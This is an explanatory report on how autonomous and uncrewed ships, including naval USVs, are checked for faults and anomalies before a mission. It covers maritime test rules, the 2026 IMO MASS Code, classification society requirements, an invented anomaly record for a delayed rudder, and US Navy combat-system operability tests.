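# Checking autonomous ship systems for abnormal behaviour before a mission

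## What has to be checked before an autonomous ship sails

An autonomous ship is a vessel on which automatic systems do some or all of the work a crew would otherwise do, such as keeping a lookout, steering, running the engines and restoring power after a blackout. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sorts these ships into four degrees of autonomy. At the first, seafarers are aboard and the automation helps them. At the second, someone elsewhere controls the ship, but seafarers aboard can take over. At the third, nobody is aboard. At the fourth, the ship's own operating system makes the decisions. A vessel that operates with nobody aboard is called an uncrewed surface vessel (USV). Crewed warships and submarines also have a lot of automation, including in their engine rooms, their weapons and the equipment that keeps the air breathable.

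Before any of these vessels leaves, someone has to make a go/no-go decision about whether to start, restrict, delay or cancel the mission. Engineers aboard can often put right a poor decision at sea, but without them it mostly can't be corrected. In *Autonomous Ships from the Perspective of Operation and Maintenance*, a doctoral thesis based on case studies and data from merchant ships, Eriksen (2021) called reliability "a very serious obstacle for unmanned ships". He reasoned that nobody can be sure how machinery will fail, that one cause can disable several machines at once (which limits the value of spare machines), and that repairs are very unlikely with nobody aboard.

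Navies are ordering uncrewed ships anyway. The US Navy ordered 30 medium-sized USVs in September 2026, at an average of $40 million each, and expects to receive the first before the end of fiscal year 2027, according to Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (2026).

### Two layers of control

Michael Roa manages the engineering of USV machinery controls at the US Naval Sea Systems Command. Roa's 2024 conference paper, *Autonomous Machinery Control Systems for Naval Unmanned Surface Vessels*, divides what such a vessel has to do for itself between two systems. The machinery control system runs the engines, generators, pumps and steering. The autonomous control system works out what the vessel should do, commands the machinery control system to do it, and receives information on speed, heading and the condition of the machinery in return.

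Suppose a USV is loitering on one engine and has to speed up to keep its place beside a warship. The autonomous control system compares the vessel's position with the plan and commands a higher speed. For US Navy vessels, a common standard, the Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA), sets the format of such messages. *PEO USC Science and Technology Directorate Portfolio and UMAA Overview* (Wilhelm, 2023) gives a velocity control command as its example of an interface, and its diagram of typical messages pairs the control messages for the engine, propulsor and rudder with a status message for each.

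If one engine can't deliver the commanded speed, the machinery control system has to start the second. It first has to open the fuel, lubricating oil and cooling water valves, line up the clutch, gearbox and shaft, and confirm every "permissive", a condition that must hold before the engine may start. On a vessel with electric propulsion, it may also need another generator running before the load rises. The power goes up only after these steps are complete. Roa wants these functions in the lower layer, close to the machines, because messages on the ship's network can arrive late or at irregular intervals. As the vessel accelerates, the machinery control system reports the new speed, and the autonomous control system can compare it with the speed it commanded.

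This can go wrong in several ways. The upper layer may order the wrong speed because its picture of the surroundings is wrong, or the order may arrive late. A switch on a valve may read "closed" when the valve is open, which prevents a working engine from starting. The speed sensor may also be off, so that both layers use the same wrong speed. Testing the engines at the pier would not reveal most of these problems.

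### Faults, failures and surprises

A fault is something wrong in a part, a setting or a piece of software. A failure is the loss of a capability the vessel is supposed to have. Faults cause failures, but a fault can exist for a long time without causing one. A fault that has not yet had a noticeable effect is called latent. Test teams usually observe anomalies rather than faults or failures. An anomaly is behaviour that differs from what somebody specified or expected, whether or not anyone knows why.

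*The Route to Autonomous Control*, a 2022 paper by Berenbaum, an engineer at the defence company L3Harris, gives the example of a cooling water tank whose level drops very gradually. The anomaly may come from a leak in the tank or from drift in the level gauge. The software Berenbaum proposes would assume a leak, isolate the tank, switch to the back-up and tell the remote operator, who would schedule maintenance to find the fault. This is sensible at sea because it prevents a cooling failure without waiting for a diagnosis, but if the gauge was at fault, the vessel has lost the use of a sound tank. Before departure, while the vessel is still at the pier, there is a much better case for finding the cause first.

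Other anomalies are not caused by faults. Roa's machinery control system would switch between duplicate machines from time to time so that they wear evenly. An operator who doesn't know this would see a healthy generator stop for no apparent reason. The software has met its specification, so the remedy is to change the operator's training, the display, or perhaps the specification itself.

Such surprises can be dangerous. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and colleagues, 2020), written for the European Maritime Safety Agency, examines highly automated ships that keep a few qualified people aboard. One danger it lists is that an operator misreads what mode the automation is in, or distrusts it, and overrides a system that was working correctly. Another is that an operator has seen the automation succeed so often that he doesn't go to the bridge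 when an alarm calls him there. The evidence comes from a two-day workshop of industry experts and the fault trees built from it (diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of causes), so it shows how accidents could happen but not how often they do.

The same study describes how a ship comes to sail with several latent faults at once. More sensors can mean more alarms. Each alarm looks minor, the crew is small and busy, and there is commercial pressure to leave port, so people acknowledge alarms without investigating them. One alarm may be for a damaged cargo hatch, which matters little in calm water. But if the ship also follows a poorly planned route through a storm, waves break over the deck and water enters through the hatch. Someone checking the alarms one at a time could have passed them all, because the danger comes from the hatch and the route together.

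### What the watch did by eye, ear and hand

On a conventional ship the people on watch catch a great deal that no instrument records. Roa compares the two kinds of vessel function by function:

| Function | Crewed vessel | Uncrewed vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Routine maintenance | Crew do it by hand | Automatic, or equipment that needs none for the length of the mission |
| Watching the equipment | Roving watch-keepers look and listen | More sensors, cameras, acoustic and vibration monitoring |
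| Preparing systems to start | Crew turn valves and start machines | Control system sets every valve and machine |
| Evening out wear | Crew swap machines, usually once a day | Control system swaps them daily or by running hours |
| Recovering from a breakdown | Crew find the problem, reset safety devices and restart | Control system assesses whether the problem has gone, then resets and restarts |
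| Fire and flooding | Crew fight the fire, shut doors and valves, start pumps | Autonomous control system directs the machinery control system to do it |

Seawater for cooling passes through a strainer, and when weed or rubbish clogs it, the diesel overheats and shuts down. A sailor would clean the strainer, but on a USV a sensor has to measure the pressure difference across it and a mechanism has to change or clean it. Accelerometers bolted to rotating machinery detect the failing bearings that a sailor would hear. Roa also suggests sampling the lubricating oil automatically and measuring the insulation in key motors continuously, so that a standby can take over before a motor burns out.

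All of this lengthens the list of things to check. Besides the strainer, it now includes the pressure sensor, the mechanism, and the software that connects them. Recovery from a breakdown is probably the hardest item to check. When a safety device has shut down an engine, an engineer normally wants to know why before pressing reset. An automatic system needs a rule for deciding that the trouble is over, so a tester has to show both that the reset works and that the system leaves the engine stopped when the trouble is still there.

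Existing standards cover only part of what has to be checked. Classification societies, which set technical rules for ships and survey them, have long had rules for engine rooms left unattended for part of the day. Those rules assume that someone returns within 24 hours to deal with whatever has built up. Roa, who is concerned with missions of 30 days or more, recommends starting with those rules, then adding the societies' newer guidance for autonomous vessels and a set of naval requirements that his command was still writing in 2024. Congress has since required a 720-hour run of propulsion and electrical plant without maintenance.

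### Who is there to do the checking

Roa expects people to be aboard a USV while its machinery starts up at the dock, while the vessel leaves and enters port, during refuelling at sea, and at shutdown. The vessel would switch to remote or autonomous control once it reaches open water. Until that handover, the people aboard could check the machinery by looking, listening and touching parts such as bearing casings.

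How long that will stay true is unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) reproduces a law of December 2025 that bars the Navy from contracting for its Modular Attack Surface Craft until it certifies that the vessels need no "human support systems". Only five months earlier the Navy's own solicitation had listed berths for eight people, for up to 14 days, as a desirable extra. (The Navy replaced that programme in March 2026 with the competition behind the September order, and the law names only the older one.)

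The *Defiant*, a 180-foot demonstrator built for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), already follows the stricter idea. It was "designed from the ground up to never accommodate a human aboard" (DARPA, 2025). People still test it, but they have to do more of the work from the pier, from another boat or through the ship's own sensors, which are also being tested.

Once the vessel has sailed, a remote operator knows only what it transmits. According to Military Times' *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing* (2026), the Navy's 2026 solicitation calls for a vessel that monitors its own health and reports its condition to the control station, but also for a mode with no radio emissions. The vessel can't report by radio in that mode, and Berenbaum points out that the longer a vessel is out of contact, the further its real condition can drift from the predicted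 one. Until contact resumes, the operator has to rely on the condition the vessel last reported.

### One more fault

A vessel with a known fault may still be fit to sail. To judge this, Roa proposes a "mission consequence analyser", software in the autonomous control system that works out whether the vessel could finish its mission after one more fault. He takes the idea from dynamic positioning, in which a vessel uses its thrusters to stay over one spot. Ships that do this have consequence analysers to determine whether they can safely carry on after something breaks.

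The calculation starts from the machinery that is working now. For each item, it works out how much thrust, electrical power and steering would remain without it, and compares that with what the mission's speed and heading require. The vessel passes if enough remains in every case.

Suppose an electrically driven USV has three 250-kilowatt generators and its mission needs 400 kilowatts. With all three working, the loss of any one leaves 500 kilowatts, which is enough. If one generator is already out of action at the pier, the other two still supply 500 kilowatts, everything on board runs, and a test of each system would find nothing wrong. But one more loss would leave only 250 kilowatts, so the mission fails the analysis. The vessel could still go on a restricted mission if a slower passage needs only 240 kilowatts.

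Roa describes the analyser as a tool for use under way, after the system has detected a failure. Its calculations don't depend on being at sea, so a shore team could also run it before departure. It would give them more information than the single "health score" that Berenbaum outlines for an operator choosing between several vessels, because a score can rank vessels without showing that the best of them would drift if one generator failed.

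The analyser counts machines that the sensors report as healthy, so it overestimates the ship's fault tolerance when one of them has a latent fault. It also removes only one item at a time, so it misses the dependent failures Eriksen describes, in which several items fail together. For example, a tank of contaminated fuel could stop all three generators. Finally, it gives no probability, so its result doesn't reflect the length of the mission. Being able to survive any single fault is a comfortable margin for a day but a much smaller one for a month.

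### The ladder of checks

Checks before a mission can be ranked roughly by how much of the vessel they exercise. The built-in test exercises the least. Equipment runs it on itself, as when a controller verifies its memory or a sensor checks its own circuit. It is quick and inexpensive, but it detects only the faults its designers thought of. In a functional test, which exercises more, people make a system do its job and observe the result, for example by ordering the rudder over and seeing whether it moves.

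A whole-system test runs the two control layers and the machinery together, so a late message or a misread valve could disrupt the speed command described earlier. The highest level of testing is an observed trial, in which the vessel does something close to its mission while people can still step in or recover it.

*Defiant* has gone through these stages more or less in order. It was in dock trials in April 2025, according to TWZ's *USX-1 Defiant Drone Ship Gets Closer To Months-Long DARPA At-Sea Demonstration* (2025). In early September it finished "pre-departure testing" (DARPA, 2025) near Port Angeles, Washington, and left on an extended demonstration. It then had to return to earlier stages. Engineers modified the ship over the winter to make it more reliable, and in 2026 it went through acceptance trials that covered perception, navigation and updates to the machinery control software,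 as Naval Technology reports. Both layers needed checking again because a change to either can disrupt what passes between them.

Even the most demanding test is shorter than the mission. In the trials that led to the September 2026 order, the vessels had to run for roughly 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles with a single input from the control station, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*, which draws on USNI News. That is an average of about 14 knots. The Navy had specified 2,500 miles at 25 knots, which takes 100 hours. One of the seven entrants did not meet the trial requirements, but a vessel that did could still have a fault that appears only on the third day or at full speed.

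How far to trust any check depends on several kinds of evidence. Written rules, including the IMO's 2026 code for autonomous ships, establish what somebody must check and record, but not whether the check finds anything. Engineers can use probability theory to turn a string of passes into a limit on how often the system might still fail. On a test bench or in a simulator, they can plant faults and count how many a check catches. Experiments with crews show whether people notice a fault, and how they treat the next alarm after a false one. Tests of AI models cover components whose behaviour comes from training data and which may have no complete specification to test against. Fault records from vehicles in service show what breaks in real use and how soon after departure. Accident investigators can reconstruct in detail how a fault got past the people and checks that should have stopped it,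 but only for voyages that ended badly.

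## Checks and records that maritime rules require

Conventional merchant ships already have to pass a few tests before they sail. The most widely applied is the steering gear test required by the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the treaty that sets minimum safety standards for merchant ships. Regulation 26 of chapter V requires the crew to do this test within 12 hours before departure.

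The crew operate the main and auxiliary steering gear, the remote controls, each steering position on the bridge, the emergency power supply and the alarms that warn of a power failure. They move the rudder through its full range and compare the angle on the bridge indicator with the rudder's actual position. They also visually inspect the gear and its linkage, and test the communication line between the bridge and the steering compartment. Every three months, they practise steering from that compartment. The flag administration (the maritime authority of the country where the ship is registered) can let ships on regular short voyages do the routine tests weekly instead.

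This is quite a good functional test. Comparing the indicator with the rudder reveals a sensor that gives a wrong reading while the steering gear works, which a test of the steering gear alone would miss. The rule on records is much weaker. The ship has to record only the date of the routine tests, so a log can comply without including any rudder angles. If the rudder responded late on one of six movements and then moved normally, regulation 26 does not require anyone to record the delay.

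The United States requires more for most self-propelled vessels of 1,600 gross tons and above in its waters. Title 33 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 164.25, also sets a 12-hour limit, which applies before entering US waters as well as before getting under way. Besides the steering gear, the crew must test:

- the internal communications and alarms used to control the vessel;
- the standby or emergency generator, for long enough to show steady temperatures and pressures;
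- the batteries for emergency lighting and power in the control and engine spaces;
- the main engine, both ahead and astern.

Section 164.11 makes the owner, master or person in charge responsible for ensuring that the tests are logged. Under section 164.53, a vessel whose required equipment stops working during a voyage may continue to its next port, subject to the Coast Guard's directions. Faults in the primary steering gear, radar and some other items must be reported. This is similar to an accepted defect, but the rule covers faults that appear under way, not ones found at the pier.

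Neither 12-hour rule mentions software. A technician could load a new version of the steering software an hour after the test, and the test would still be recent enough to count.

### Tests of vital automation

Other US rules, in part 62 of title 46, set design requirements for automatic control of a vessel's vital systems, such as propulsion, steering, emergency power, and protection against fire and flooding. Automatic controls must be fail-safe, meaning that a failure leaves the system in the least harmful state. Designers must also submit a failure analysis for systems such as propulsion controls and automatic power management.

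Part 61 requires tests based on that analysis. The first tests take place after installation and before the vessel receives its first certificate of inspection. Safety tests are then repeated every year, covering the primary and alternative controls, the alarms, the power sources, the interlocks and the means of overriding the automation. A vessel could make dozens of voyages between two of these tests, because they are not tied to departures.

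The written procedure for the annual tests has to give the state of the equipment at the start, the settings at which alarms and safety devices act, and the result the tester should expect. This would be worth copying in checks before a mission, because testers can easily recognise an unexpected result when the expected one is written down.

Testers also may not simulate a condition with artificial signals or deliberate misadjustment unless the real condition would damage equipment or endanger people. Even then, they should simulate it at the sensor. For example, cutting off oil to a running engine would wreck it, so to test the alarm for low lubricating oil pressure, the tester applies a low test pressure to the sensor. Typing a low value into the control software would be quicker, but it would not test the sensor or its wiring, so the alarm would pass even if the sensor had failed.

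### Engine rooms left alone for a day

A ship that meets a classification society's rules for unattended engine rooms receives a notation, a short code on its class certificate. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) uses ACCU, the Norwegian society DNV uses E0, and Lloyd's Register in Britain uses UMS. Chapter II-1 of SOLAS contains the matching international rules.

These rules replace the engineer on watch with alarms, automatic changeover and automatic shutdown. If an essential engine pump stops, the standby pump starts and an alarm sounds. If a fault poses an immediate danger, a safety system shuts down the affected machinery. An alarm sounds in the engineers' cabins if nobody answers it in the engine control room within a limited time.

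So the design still relies on an engineer elsewhere on the ship. The automation keeps things safe until the engineer arrives to find the cause, repair the fault and restart the machine. A vessel with no one aboard has nobody in the cabins to answer the alarm. A remote operator can acknowledge it and perhaps restart the engine, but can't replace a split hose.

Routine work is the other reason for the 24-hour limit that Roa described. SOLAS requires the bilge wells, which collect leaked liquid at the bottom of the ship, to hold the normal drainage of the unattended period. If a pump seal drips two litres of water an hour, 48 litres collect in a day, and an engineer would see the water on the next round. Over a 30-day mission, the same leak produces 1,440 litres, which the vessel must also dispose of lawfully because the water probably contains oil. Strainers also clog gradually, and lubricating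 oil levels gradually fall.

A 30-day mission is therefore 30 unattended periods in a row, without the usual visits in between. An unattended-engine-room notation shows that the alarms and shutdowns work, but not that the machinery can run without those visits. A shore team would need a long unattended run to find that out.

### Dynamic positioning as a model

The offshore industry has the most developed routine for checking automation before a vessel relies on it. Vessels with dynamic positioning often hold position within metres of an oil platform or above divers. Drifting off can kill people, so the checks focus on what happens after a failure.

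The IMO's guidelines for dynamically positioned vessels, issued in 1994 and revised in 2017, define three equipment classes. A class 1 vessel may lose position after a single fault. A class 2 vessel must hold position after a single fault in any active component, such as a generator, a thruster or a remotely controlled valve. A class 3 vessel must also hold position after losing a whole compartment to fire or flooding. For classes 2 and 3, one mistaken action by an operator also counts as a single fault if it is reasonably likely.

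Engineers carry out a failure modes and effects analysis to show that a vessel meets its class. They list the ways each component can fail and work out how each failure would affect the vessel's position. Then they test the predictions on the water. If the analysis predicts that the vessel will hold position after losing one switchboard, the trial team switches that board off and checks whether it does. A wrong prediction may point to a hidden connection, such as two thrusters that share a control supply although the drawings show separate supplies.

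The vessel repeats the important tests every year and has a full survey at least every five years. It also needs a survey after significant repairs or alterations. The guidelines require it to keep the test reports and a record of modifications aboard.

Annual trials can't catch faults that develop afterwards, so the operators also go through a vessel-specific checklist on arrival before each operation, usually at a safe distance from the platform. They confirm that the power system is configured as the failure analysis assumed, because a single switch setting can remove a class 2 vessel's protection. For example, it may connect two switchboards that the analysis treated as separate. The operators also watch how steadily the vessel holds position for a while.

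Finally, the people involved agree beforehand which faults will stop the work. They write this down as activity-specific operating guidelines, a table of conditions, colours and actions. A simplified, invented version for a supply vessel beside a platform might look like this:

| Condition | Status | Action |
|---|---|---|
| All equipment for the task works and the vessel stays within 2 metres of its set position | Green | Continue |
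| One of four position sensors fails | Blue | Tell the master and the platform, and assess the risk before continuing |
| One more fault could make the vessel lose position | Yellow | Stop work, disconnect hoses and prepare to leave |
| The vessel is losing position | Red | Leave at once |

With such a table, nobody has to argue about a lost generator while the client waits and the weather window closes. The yellow row follows from the same reasoning as Roa's consequence analyser, which is to stop work while the vessel is still in position. An uncrewed ship could have a similar table for use at the pier, with rows based on its mission.

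The dynamic positioning model doesn't transfer completely to uncrewed ships. A supply vessel can normally drop its hoses and move away within minutes to open water, where its crew can make repairs. An uncrewed ship 500 miles out has no comparably safe option, which is a reason to put more conditions in the yellow row before departure. Dynamic positioning is also a narrower task than navigation. It is easy to measure whether a ship has held its position, but if a navigation system passes another ship too closely, instruments may not register the mistake.

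### The international code of 2026

In May 2026 the IMO adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which has applied on a voluntary basis since 1 July. It covers cargo ships with remotely operated or autonomous functions, including ships with people aboard to do other work. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), the code applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. The resolution adopting the code invites governments to apply it to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable. The code excludes warships and other government ships in non-commercial service, so it doesn't apply to the US Navy's uncrewed vessels.

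The code is goal-based, so it mostly sets results to achieve and leaves the method to the designer and the flag administration. It uses "should" throughout, and none of its 24 chapters lists the tests to run before departure.

#### Knowing when the ship is outside its limits

The code has two sets of operating limits rather than a list of tests. Each autonomous system has its own limits, called its "operational design domain", which cover such things as wind, waves, area and foreseeable malfunctions. The ship as a whole has an "operational envelope". The code's central requirement for self-monitoring is that each system should be able to detect whether it is currently within its own limits.

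Suppose a cargo ship's camera-based lookout is approved for visibility above two miles, and fog reduces visibility to one mile, putting the lookout outside its limits. If the envelope allows the ship to continue at lower speed on radar, the ship is in what the code calls a degraded state. If the radar then fails too, the ship leaves its envelope and should enter a fallback state, a condition fixed in advance, such as stopping in open water or anchoring. If the ship goes beyond its fallback states, the operator turns to a contingency plan.

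IMO requires testable fallback responses, and the ship should be able to notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state. Depending on the risk assessment, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time. The machinery has to support these states and tolerate a lost data link. A shore team can test this at the pier by cutting the link and checking whether the ship starts the right response, raises the alert and recovers when the link returns.

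The chapter on operations uses "fallback state" only for a ship that can't stay within its envelope, but the chapter on system design uses it for a system that keeps working at reduced performance, which sounds more like a degraded state. A team that logs these events would have to choose one meaning, or its counts from different ships won't be comparable.

#### A readiness check in pieces

Although the code has no departure checklist, a team could assemble much of one from separate clauses:

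- The design documents should state what an autonomous system needs before anyone activates it.
- The navigation system should confirm to the master that it has received the voyage plan correctly, and should not be able to use the plan until the master has verified and approved it.
- The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, independent of that system and immediate.
- After an update to a remote control station, tests should show that it still works with the equipment on the ship.
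- A master who takes over command at a remote centre should have enough time to become fully familiar with the ship and its situation.

SOLAS also still applies because the code only supplements it, so in principle the steering must be tested within 12 hours before departure. But the regulation is written for a ship's crew, who do the test, look at the linkage, and talk between the bridge and the steering compartment. On an uncrewed ship, a shore party might do this at the pier, or a camera might replace the visual inspection. The code lets a flag administration record exemptions and equivalent arrangements on the ship's SOLAS certificate, so the requirements could well differ from one flag to another.

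The code covers software changes more closely than the older rules do. A ship needs an additional survey after any major update that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of a software system. Its concept of operations, the document that describes what the ship does and how, needs another review after any change of hardware, software, operation or management. The survey requirement is difficult to apply because it depends on what an update "may" affect. The code gives no threshold for what counts as major, and a developer who considers a patch trivial is poorly placed to judge its possible effects.

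A new ship can also start work before all its tests are finished if the flag administration issues a provisional certificate for a set area and period. The administration can do this once the individual systems have passed their tests and it has accepted any simulation results. During this period the ship should have extra protection, such as a different mode of operation from the final one. For example, a ship designed to sail with no one aboard might first sail with people aboard.

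#### People who can take over

The IMO requires every ship to have a human master in every mode of operation. The master may be ashore if nobody is aboard. Crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from the autonomous functions.

Friedman (2026), a scholar of international law, argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that this requirement conflicts with the code's definition of autonomy. Working from an advanced draft, Friedman doubts that a function can be completely autonomous in practice if people must stand ready to control it. The adopted text keeps both the requirement and the definition. It defines "autonomous" as working without human intervention under specified conditions, which eases the conflict somewhat, since someone can be ready to intervene without doing so.

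The required takeover is a safety function, so the people who check a ship need to test both the link and the operator. A successful override is stronger evidence when the operator was watching three other ships than when an engineer was expecting to take over.

#### What the ship has to record

The code calls for much fuller records than the date that SOLAS requires ships to log for a steering test. The logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct a complete record of the ship's operation, including automated decisions. They should survive an incident and be available to the flag administration and accident investigators. Annual surveys should include an inspection of operational records where appropriate.

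The minimum storage time is 30 days, which is short for a long mission. If a ship tests its steering at the pier, sails the next day and returns after 30 days, an operator who stores data for only the minimum could have overwritten the test by then and would soon lose the data from the first day at sea. If a fault appeared on the last day, nobody could check the test data for early signs of it. It is sensible to save the departure tests separately and keep them at least until someone has reviewed the voyage.

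An earlier draft was more explicit about unusual events. It included a provision, bracketed because the wording was not yet agreed, that the ship should automatically record each time its navigation system operated in a degraded state or carried out a fallback response. In *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS, the association of the main classification societies, proposed removing it because they believed other clauses, mainly the general one on data logging, already covered the point. The adopted navigation chapter doesn't contain it. A complete record would include these events, but an inspector will find them more easily in a dated list of fallbacks than in a month of raw data.

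The code also distinguishes between silencing an alert and dealing with it. Qualified people, aboard or remote, should monitor faults and "abnormal conditions", verify the cause and take corrective action. Where practicable, one situation should produce no more than one alert, and alerts should explain the consequences. This addresses the danger Øie and colleagues described, that a busy crew might acknowledge alarms without investigating them. The code doesn't settle whether the ship may sail while the cause is still unknown.

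#### The way to a binding code

The IMO's next decisions are due at a committee session in December 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), the session will re-establish a working group to develop a framework for an "experience-building phase", in which governments and industry try out the voluntary code. The U.S. Coast Guard expects the session to finalise that framework, along with a way for users to submit data and show where the code needs changes.

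Work on a mandatory version is planned for 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) treats 2032 as the earliest date and reports that the committee may have to revisit the timetable. It also notes that the IMO can adopt the mandatory code before the experience-building phase is complete. Adopting it that early would be unfortunate for pre-departure checks in particular, because data from real voyages are needed to show which checks find faults.

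### Three classification societies

Until then, much of the detail comes from class rules, which navies can also choose to use. ABS, DNV and Lloyd's Register have each published requirements for autonomous vessels, organised in different ways.

| Society | Requirements | What the approval describes |
|---|---|---|
| ABS | Notations AUTONOMOUS and REMOTE-CON | The particular function, how closely people supervise it, and where they are |
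| DNV | AROS notations, in force since 2025 | The function (navigation, engineering, operations or safety), the mode, from decision support to full autonomy, and the place of control |
| Lloyd's Register | *Code for Unmanned Marine Systems* (2017) | The whole craft, with goals for areas such as structure, stability, control, navigation and propulsion |

The ABS and DNV systems are easier to use for a go/no-go decision than the Lloyd's Register code. If a ship is approved for autonomous navigation under supervision and the mission includes ten hours without a data link, anyone comparing the approval with the mission can see the mismatch. With the Lloyd's Register code, they would have to check the concept of operations. The code's advantage is that it was written for uncrewed craft, including underwater vehicles, so its goals don't assume a ship with cabins and a bridge.

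All three societies belong to IACS and share its requirement for computer-based systems, E22, which the IMO's code cites. E22 sorts systems into three categories by the harm a failure could do, and sets the strictest tests for the category in which failure could be immediately dangerous. It also requires control over software changes, so that the people responsible can tell which version is installed and what has changed since the approved version. This may be the most useful requirement for a team at the pier, because a test result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

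Class approval covers the ship's design and its condition at the last survey, so the operator still has to determine the ship's condition on the day of the mission.

### A filled-in anomaly record

The fields needed to record unexpected behaviour already exist in different places, but none of these rules combines them in a single form. The US automation tests record the state of the equipment and the expected result. Offshore operators who report a loss of position describe the weather, the equipment in use, the sequence of events and the cause. Requirement E22 makes the software version traceable, and IMO's maintenance chapter adds the verified cause and the corrective action.

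The record below combines these fields. The ship, an uncrewed coastal cargo vessel, and all the readings are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and place | 12 October, 04:12, alongside, six hours before planned departure |
| Software | Autonomous control system 5.1; machinery control system 3.8; message gateway between them 7.3, installed 10 October (previously 7.2) |
| Equipment state | Both steering pumps running; shore power connected; data link normal |
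| Conditions | Wind 8 knots, no current, ship stationary |
| Command | Autonomous control system orders rudder 20 degrees to starboard |
| Expected behaviour | Rudder starts to move within 1 second and reaches 20 degrees within 10 seconds |
| Observed behaviour | Rudder stays still for 6 seconds, then moves normally and reaches 20 degrees after 15 seconds. Bridge indicator agrees with the scale on the rudder stock throughout |
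| Alerts | None |
| Attempts to reproduce | Same command 20 times from the autonomous control system: 3 delays of 5 to 7 seconds. Same command 20 times from the machinery control panel: no delay |
| Cause | Not verified. Gateway 7.3 suspected |
| Possible effect | At 12 knots the ship travels about 37 metres in 6 seconds before it begins to turn |
| Decision | Delay departure. Restore gateway 7.2, repeat both sets of 20 commands, then repeat the full steering test |
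| Data saved | Gateway and steering logs from 10 October onward, copied ashore |
| Signed | Test leader, for the observations; master at the remote operations centre, for the decision |

This rudder would probably have passed the SOLAS test, because it moved through its full range, the indicator was right and no alarm was missing. The delay was detected only because someone had written down how quickly the rudder should respond. The two sets of repeats then narrowed down the possible causes, since the fault appeared only when the command came through the gateway.

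The record lists the suspected cause separately from the observations so that the next engineer can disagree with it. Restoring version 7.2 is also a software change, so the team has to repeat the steering test even though the first one was done less than 12 hours ago. Under the IMO's code, the team should also ask the flag administration whether the ship needs an additional survey. If the master had chosen to sail with the delay as an accepted defect, the decision field would need a restriction, such as a lower speed near other ships, and a repair deadline.

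## How warships test their weapons systems

The rudder in that record had a scale on its stock, so anyone could see whether it had moved as ordered. A warship's missiles are harder to check because the crew can't fire one as a daily test. US Navy crews feed artificial targets into their own radars and follow the signal through the ship up to the moment of firing. Public Navy training manuals describe this procedure for an earlier generation of ships. The consoles and computers have changed since, but the way the tests fit together is still a useful example for checking any vessel that can't do its real job in port.

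### Three levels of test

The manuals divide the tests into three levels. At the lowest level, technicians test single pieces of equipment, for example by measuring a transmitter's power and frequency or the response of the servos that point an antenna. This takes a long time and may need extra test gear to supply an input. At the middle level, they test a subsystem, meaning two or more pieces of equipment that work together, such as a fire control radar (which follows a target closely enough to aim a weapon at it) and its computer. The most important subsystem test is a fixed sequence of steps that exercises every critical function in the subsystem's main mode. At the highest level, a mostly automatic test runs the whole combat system together. It shows whether the sensors give the same position for a target and whether data pass correctly between subsystems.

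The whole-system test exercises the most equipment, but it gives only an overview because testing every requirement at that level would take an impractical number of instruments and people. According to the manuals, confidence that the ship is ready therefore depends mainly on the two lower levels. For example, a radar transmitter might drop to 70 per cent of its proper power. An artificial target injected into the receiver doesn't depend on the transmitter, so it would still appear on every console and the whole-system test would pass. A technician measuring the transmitter's power would find the fault.

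The whole-system test is still worth running because it usually reveals major faults in a subsystem, and the crew often first notice them during this test.

According to *System Testing*, part of a Navy training text on missile systems, the tests mostly don't overlap, so a system test doesn't repeat an equipment check. This saves work, but if the crew skip an equipment check, no other test makes up for it. Before a mission, someone should check when the crew last did each lower-level test, as well as the latest whole-system result.

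Engineers decide how often to schedule each test based on the function's importance, its reliability and the expected time between failures. Crews test critical functions often even if they rarely fail. Some missile systems have 12 different weekly tests. The crew runs two a day from Monday to Saturday, so that each fire control system and launcher arm gets a different problem every day. Crews may test less common modes, such as firing at surface ships or operating with some equipment out of action, only monthly, quarterly or less often. A crew whose next mission depends on one of these modes would do well to test it ahead of schedule.

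Testing machines one at a time can easily miss misalignment, because each radar can work perfectly while pointing in a slightly different direction from the others. If a search radar reports a target 20 nautical miles away and the fire control radar points one degree to the side, the fire control beam is centred about 650 metres from the target and may never find it. To check alignment, the crew compare the range, bearing and elevation from the sensor under test with those from a reference sensor. Alignment work often requires shore facilities, ideal weather and a lot of data, so it is best finished before the ship leaves. Technicians also need an accurate log of earlier alignments, because an adjustment based on bad reference data can misalign a healthy system.

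### The daily system operability test

The daily system operability test covers the missile system in its normal mode, which is usually defence against aircraft. *Daily System Operability Test*, another part of the Navy's training material, describes a typical test.

Before a test starts, the people at each station follow a checklist of equipment to turn on and switches to set. A test conductor then calls out numbered steps in order, and people around the ship report as they complete them.

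The first step is to insert an artificial target into the search radar at a known range, bearing and elevation. The signal travels through the ship's normal circuits, and operators check it on their consoles. On systems that don't test detection, an operator inserts the target at a test console, after the search radar, so passing the test is little evidence that the radar works.

The crew then assign a fire control system to the target and check that the system has received the target's correct position. A signal generator feeds the fire control radar a simulated echo, sometimes with simulated jamming, and an operator watches how well the radar finds the target and locks on. This tests only the parts of the receiver after the point where the signal enters. The US rules for automation on merchant ships deal with the same problem by requiring testers to simulate a condition at the sensor.

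Once the radar has a steady track, the launcher loads a training missile. The crew have to verify that it is a training missile, because otherwise the test would launch a live one, which has happened, according to the manual.

Next, the artificial target starts to move like an incoming aircraft. The crew watch whether the radar follows it smoothly, whether the launcher turns to the position the computer ordered, and whether the orders to the missile are correct. Displays show when the target is within range and the launcher has a clear bearing to fire. If everything is in order, the crew close the firing circuit and check that the launcher station shows a proper firing indication. The training missile stays where it is, but the next step requires an empty rail, so the launcher operator presses a button that simulates one, an electrical "lie" in the manual's words, to let the test continue.

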